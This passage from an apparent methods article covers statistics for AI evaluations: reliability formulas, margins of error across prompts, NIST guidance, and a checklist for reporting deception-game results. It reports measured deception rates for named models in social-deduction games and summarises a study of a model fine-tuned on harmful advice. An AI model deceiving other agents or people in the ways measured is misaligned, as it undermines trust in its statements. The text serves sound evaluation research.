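| All agents told that one of them is informed | GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate fell by 90 points (Casey and colleagues) |
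| Informed agent told that the death room is permanently fatal | Claude Opus 5's rate fell by 24 points, the others changed by less than 10 (Casey and colleagues) |
| Model playing the villager in Mini-Mafia | Correct votes ranged from 51% to 86% (Costa and Vicente) |

The second row concerns a model Kaplan trained on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it turned down extra resources about as often as a version trained only on good advice, and the equivalence calculation put the difference within 3 points. With reasoning switched off, the same weights turned down extra resources at a rate 30 points lower. The narrow interval was correct for the setting Kaplan tested, with reasoning on, but did not predict the result with reasoning off.

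For a benchmark with $T$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues calculate their reliability coefficient for a ranking of models as

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{V}{V+N},\qquad N=\frac{V_T}{T}+\frac{V_S}{S}+\frac{V_R}{TS}.$$

Here $V$ is the variance between models that persists across conditions, and $N$ is the noise. $V_T$ and $V_S$ are the variances in the models' relative advantages across tasks and across scaffolds, and $V_R$ is the remaining variance. Adding tasks would have helped so little in their data because it leaves $V_S/S$ unchanged.

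They also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, but 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation. Both estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58. The study did not vary prompts or opponents, so the corresponding terms for deception games are unknown.

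For a claim about several kinds of task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A similar calculation suggests spreading the games in a deception study over several prompts. Suppose the true gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each model plays 388 games, with rates near 50% and 60%. With one prompt, the ordinary margin of error is ±7 points, but the margin for prompts in general is ±21. Dividing the same games among five prompts reduces the latter to ±11. A study with only one prompt cannot estimate how much the gap varies between prompts, so it supports a claim about that prompt only.

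### How often researchers use tests, and what official guidance asks for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Foerster and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It is usually quoted as finding that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The review covers benchmarks in general, and recent papers on deception games often do include a test or an interval. They more commonly make errors that a count of papers using statistics would miss, such as treating transcripts from the same game as independent.

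*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responds to three common faults in evaluation practice: leaving assumptions unstated, confusing different notions of performance, and quantifying uncertainty poorly. It distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of questions like them, which needs a different calculation. Similarly, a deception rate in ten chosen scenarios needs a different margin of error from a rate across scenarios in general. The paper recommends multilevel models for this purpose and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

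A second NIST document, AI 800-2, describes voluntary practices for the whole process of running a benchmark. The initial draft was open for comment until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the process as having three stages, which are choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

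Neither document is specifically about games in which models affect each other's results. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes interpreting results and testing agents from its scope, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. Researchers who run deception games therefore have to make most choices about units, opponents and judges themselves, and readers can check those choices only if the paper states them.

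### A model results paragraph and a checklist

A paragraph on GLM-5.2 and Luna could read as follows.

> GLM-5.2 deceived in 38 of 49 runs as the informed agent (78%) and GPT-5.6 Luna in 24 of 49 (49%), a difference of 29 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval 9 to 45). Each run was a separate game, counted as one observation. Both models faced nearly the same mix of opponents. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.006, but the difference is not significant after Holm's correction for 28 comparisons. Three judge models labeled the messages. In a check of 24 runs from all eight models, three people agreed with the resulting classifications 91% of the time on average. The rates are not corrected for judge errors. The result applies to the baseline prompt, these opponents and this scaffold.

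For Sonnet and Luna, the corresponding first sentence would end with "a difference of 10 points (−9 to 29)". Another sentence would state that the study had no equivalence margin and cannot rule out a large difference.

The checklist covers what a reader needs in order to check or reuse a comparison.

1. **Unit.** State what counts as one independent observation and why. If it is not the whole game, explain how the analysis handles dependence.
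2. **Games and clusters.** Give the number of games for each model in each role, along with the number of seeds, scenarios and statements. Percentages need their counts.
3. **Exclusions.** List failed, replayed and excluded games for each model with the reasons, and give the main result with and without them.
4. **Opponents and conditions.** Name the opponents and how often each model met them. Include the exact prompts, rules, scaffold, model versions, reasoning settings and dates.
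5. **Test.** Name the test and whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and say whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results. If they checked the results early, give the stopping rule.
6. **Effect size and interval.** Give both rates, their difference and the interval, and name the interval method. For a claim of equivalence, give the margin and when the researchers set it.
7. **Comparisons made.** Count every comparison, including the ones that the paper does not discuss, and name the correction. Mark those that the researchers thought of after seeing the data.
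8. **Judge validation.** Give the number of human labels for each model, how the researchers chose the statements, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals.
9. **Data release.** Publish the result of every game, the schedule with its seeds, the full logs, the judge's labels and the analysis code.

The last item lets other researchers correct mistakes in the first eight. Casey and colleagues plan to release the game's configuration, schedules, logs, message labels and code. Anyone who prefers a narrower definition of deception could then recount the runs from the stored labels without playing a new game. Rerunning the judges would cost about $35 per set of 392 runs.
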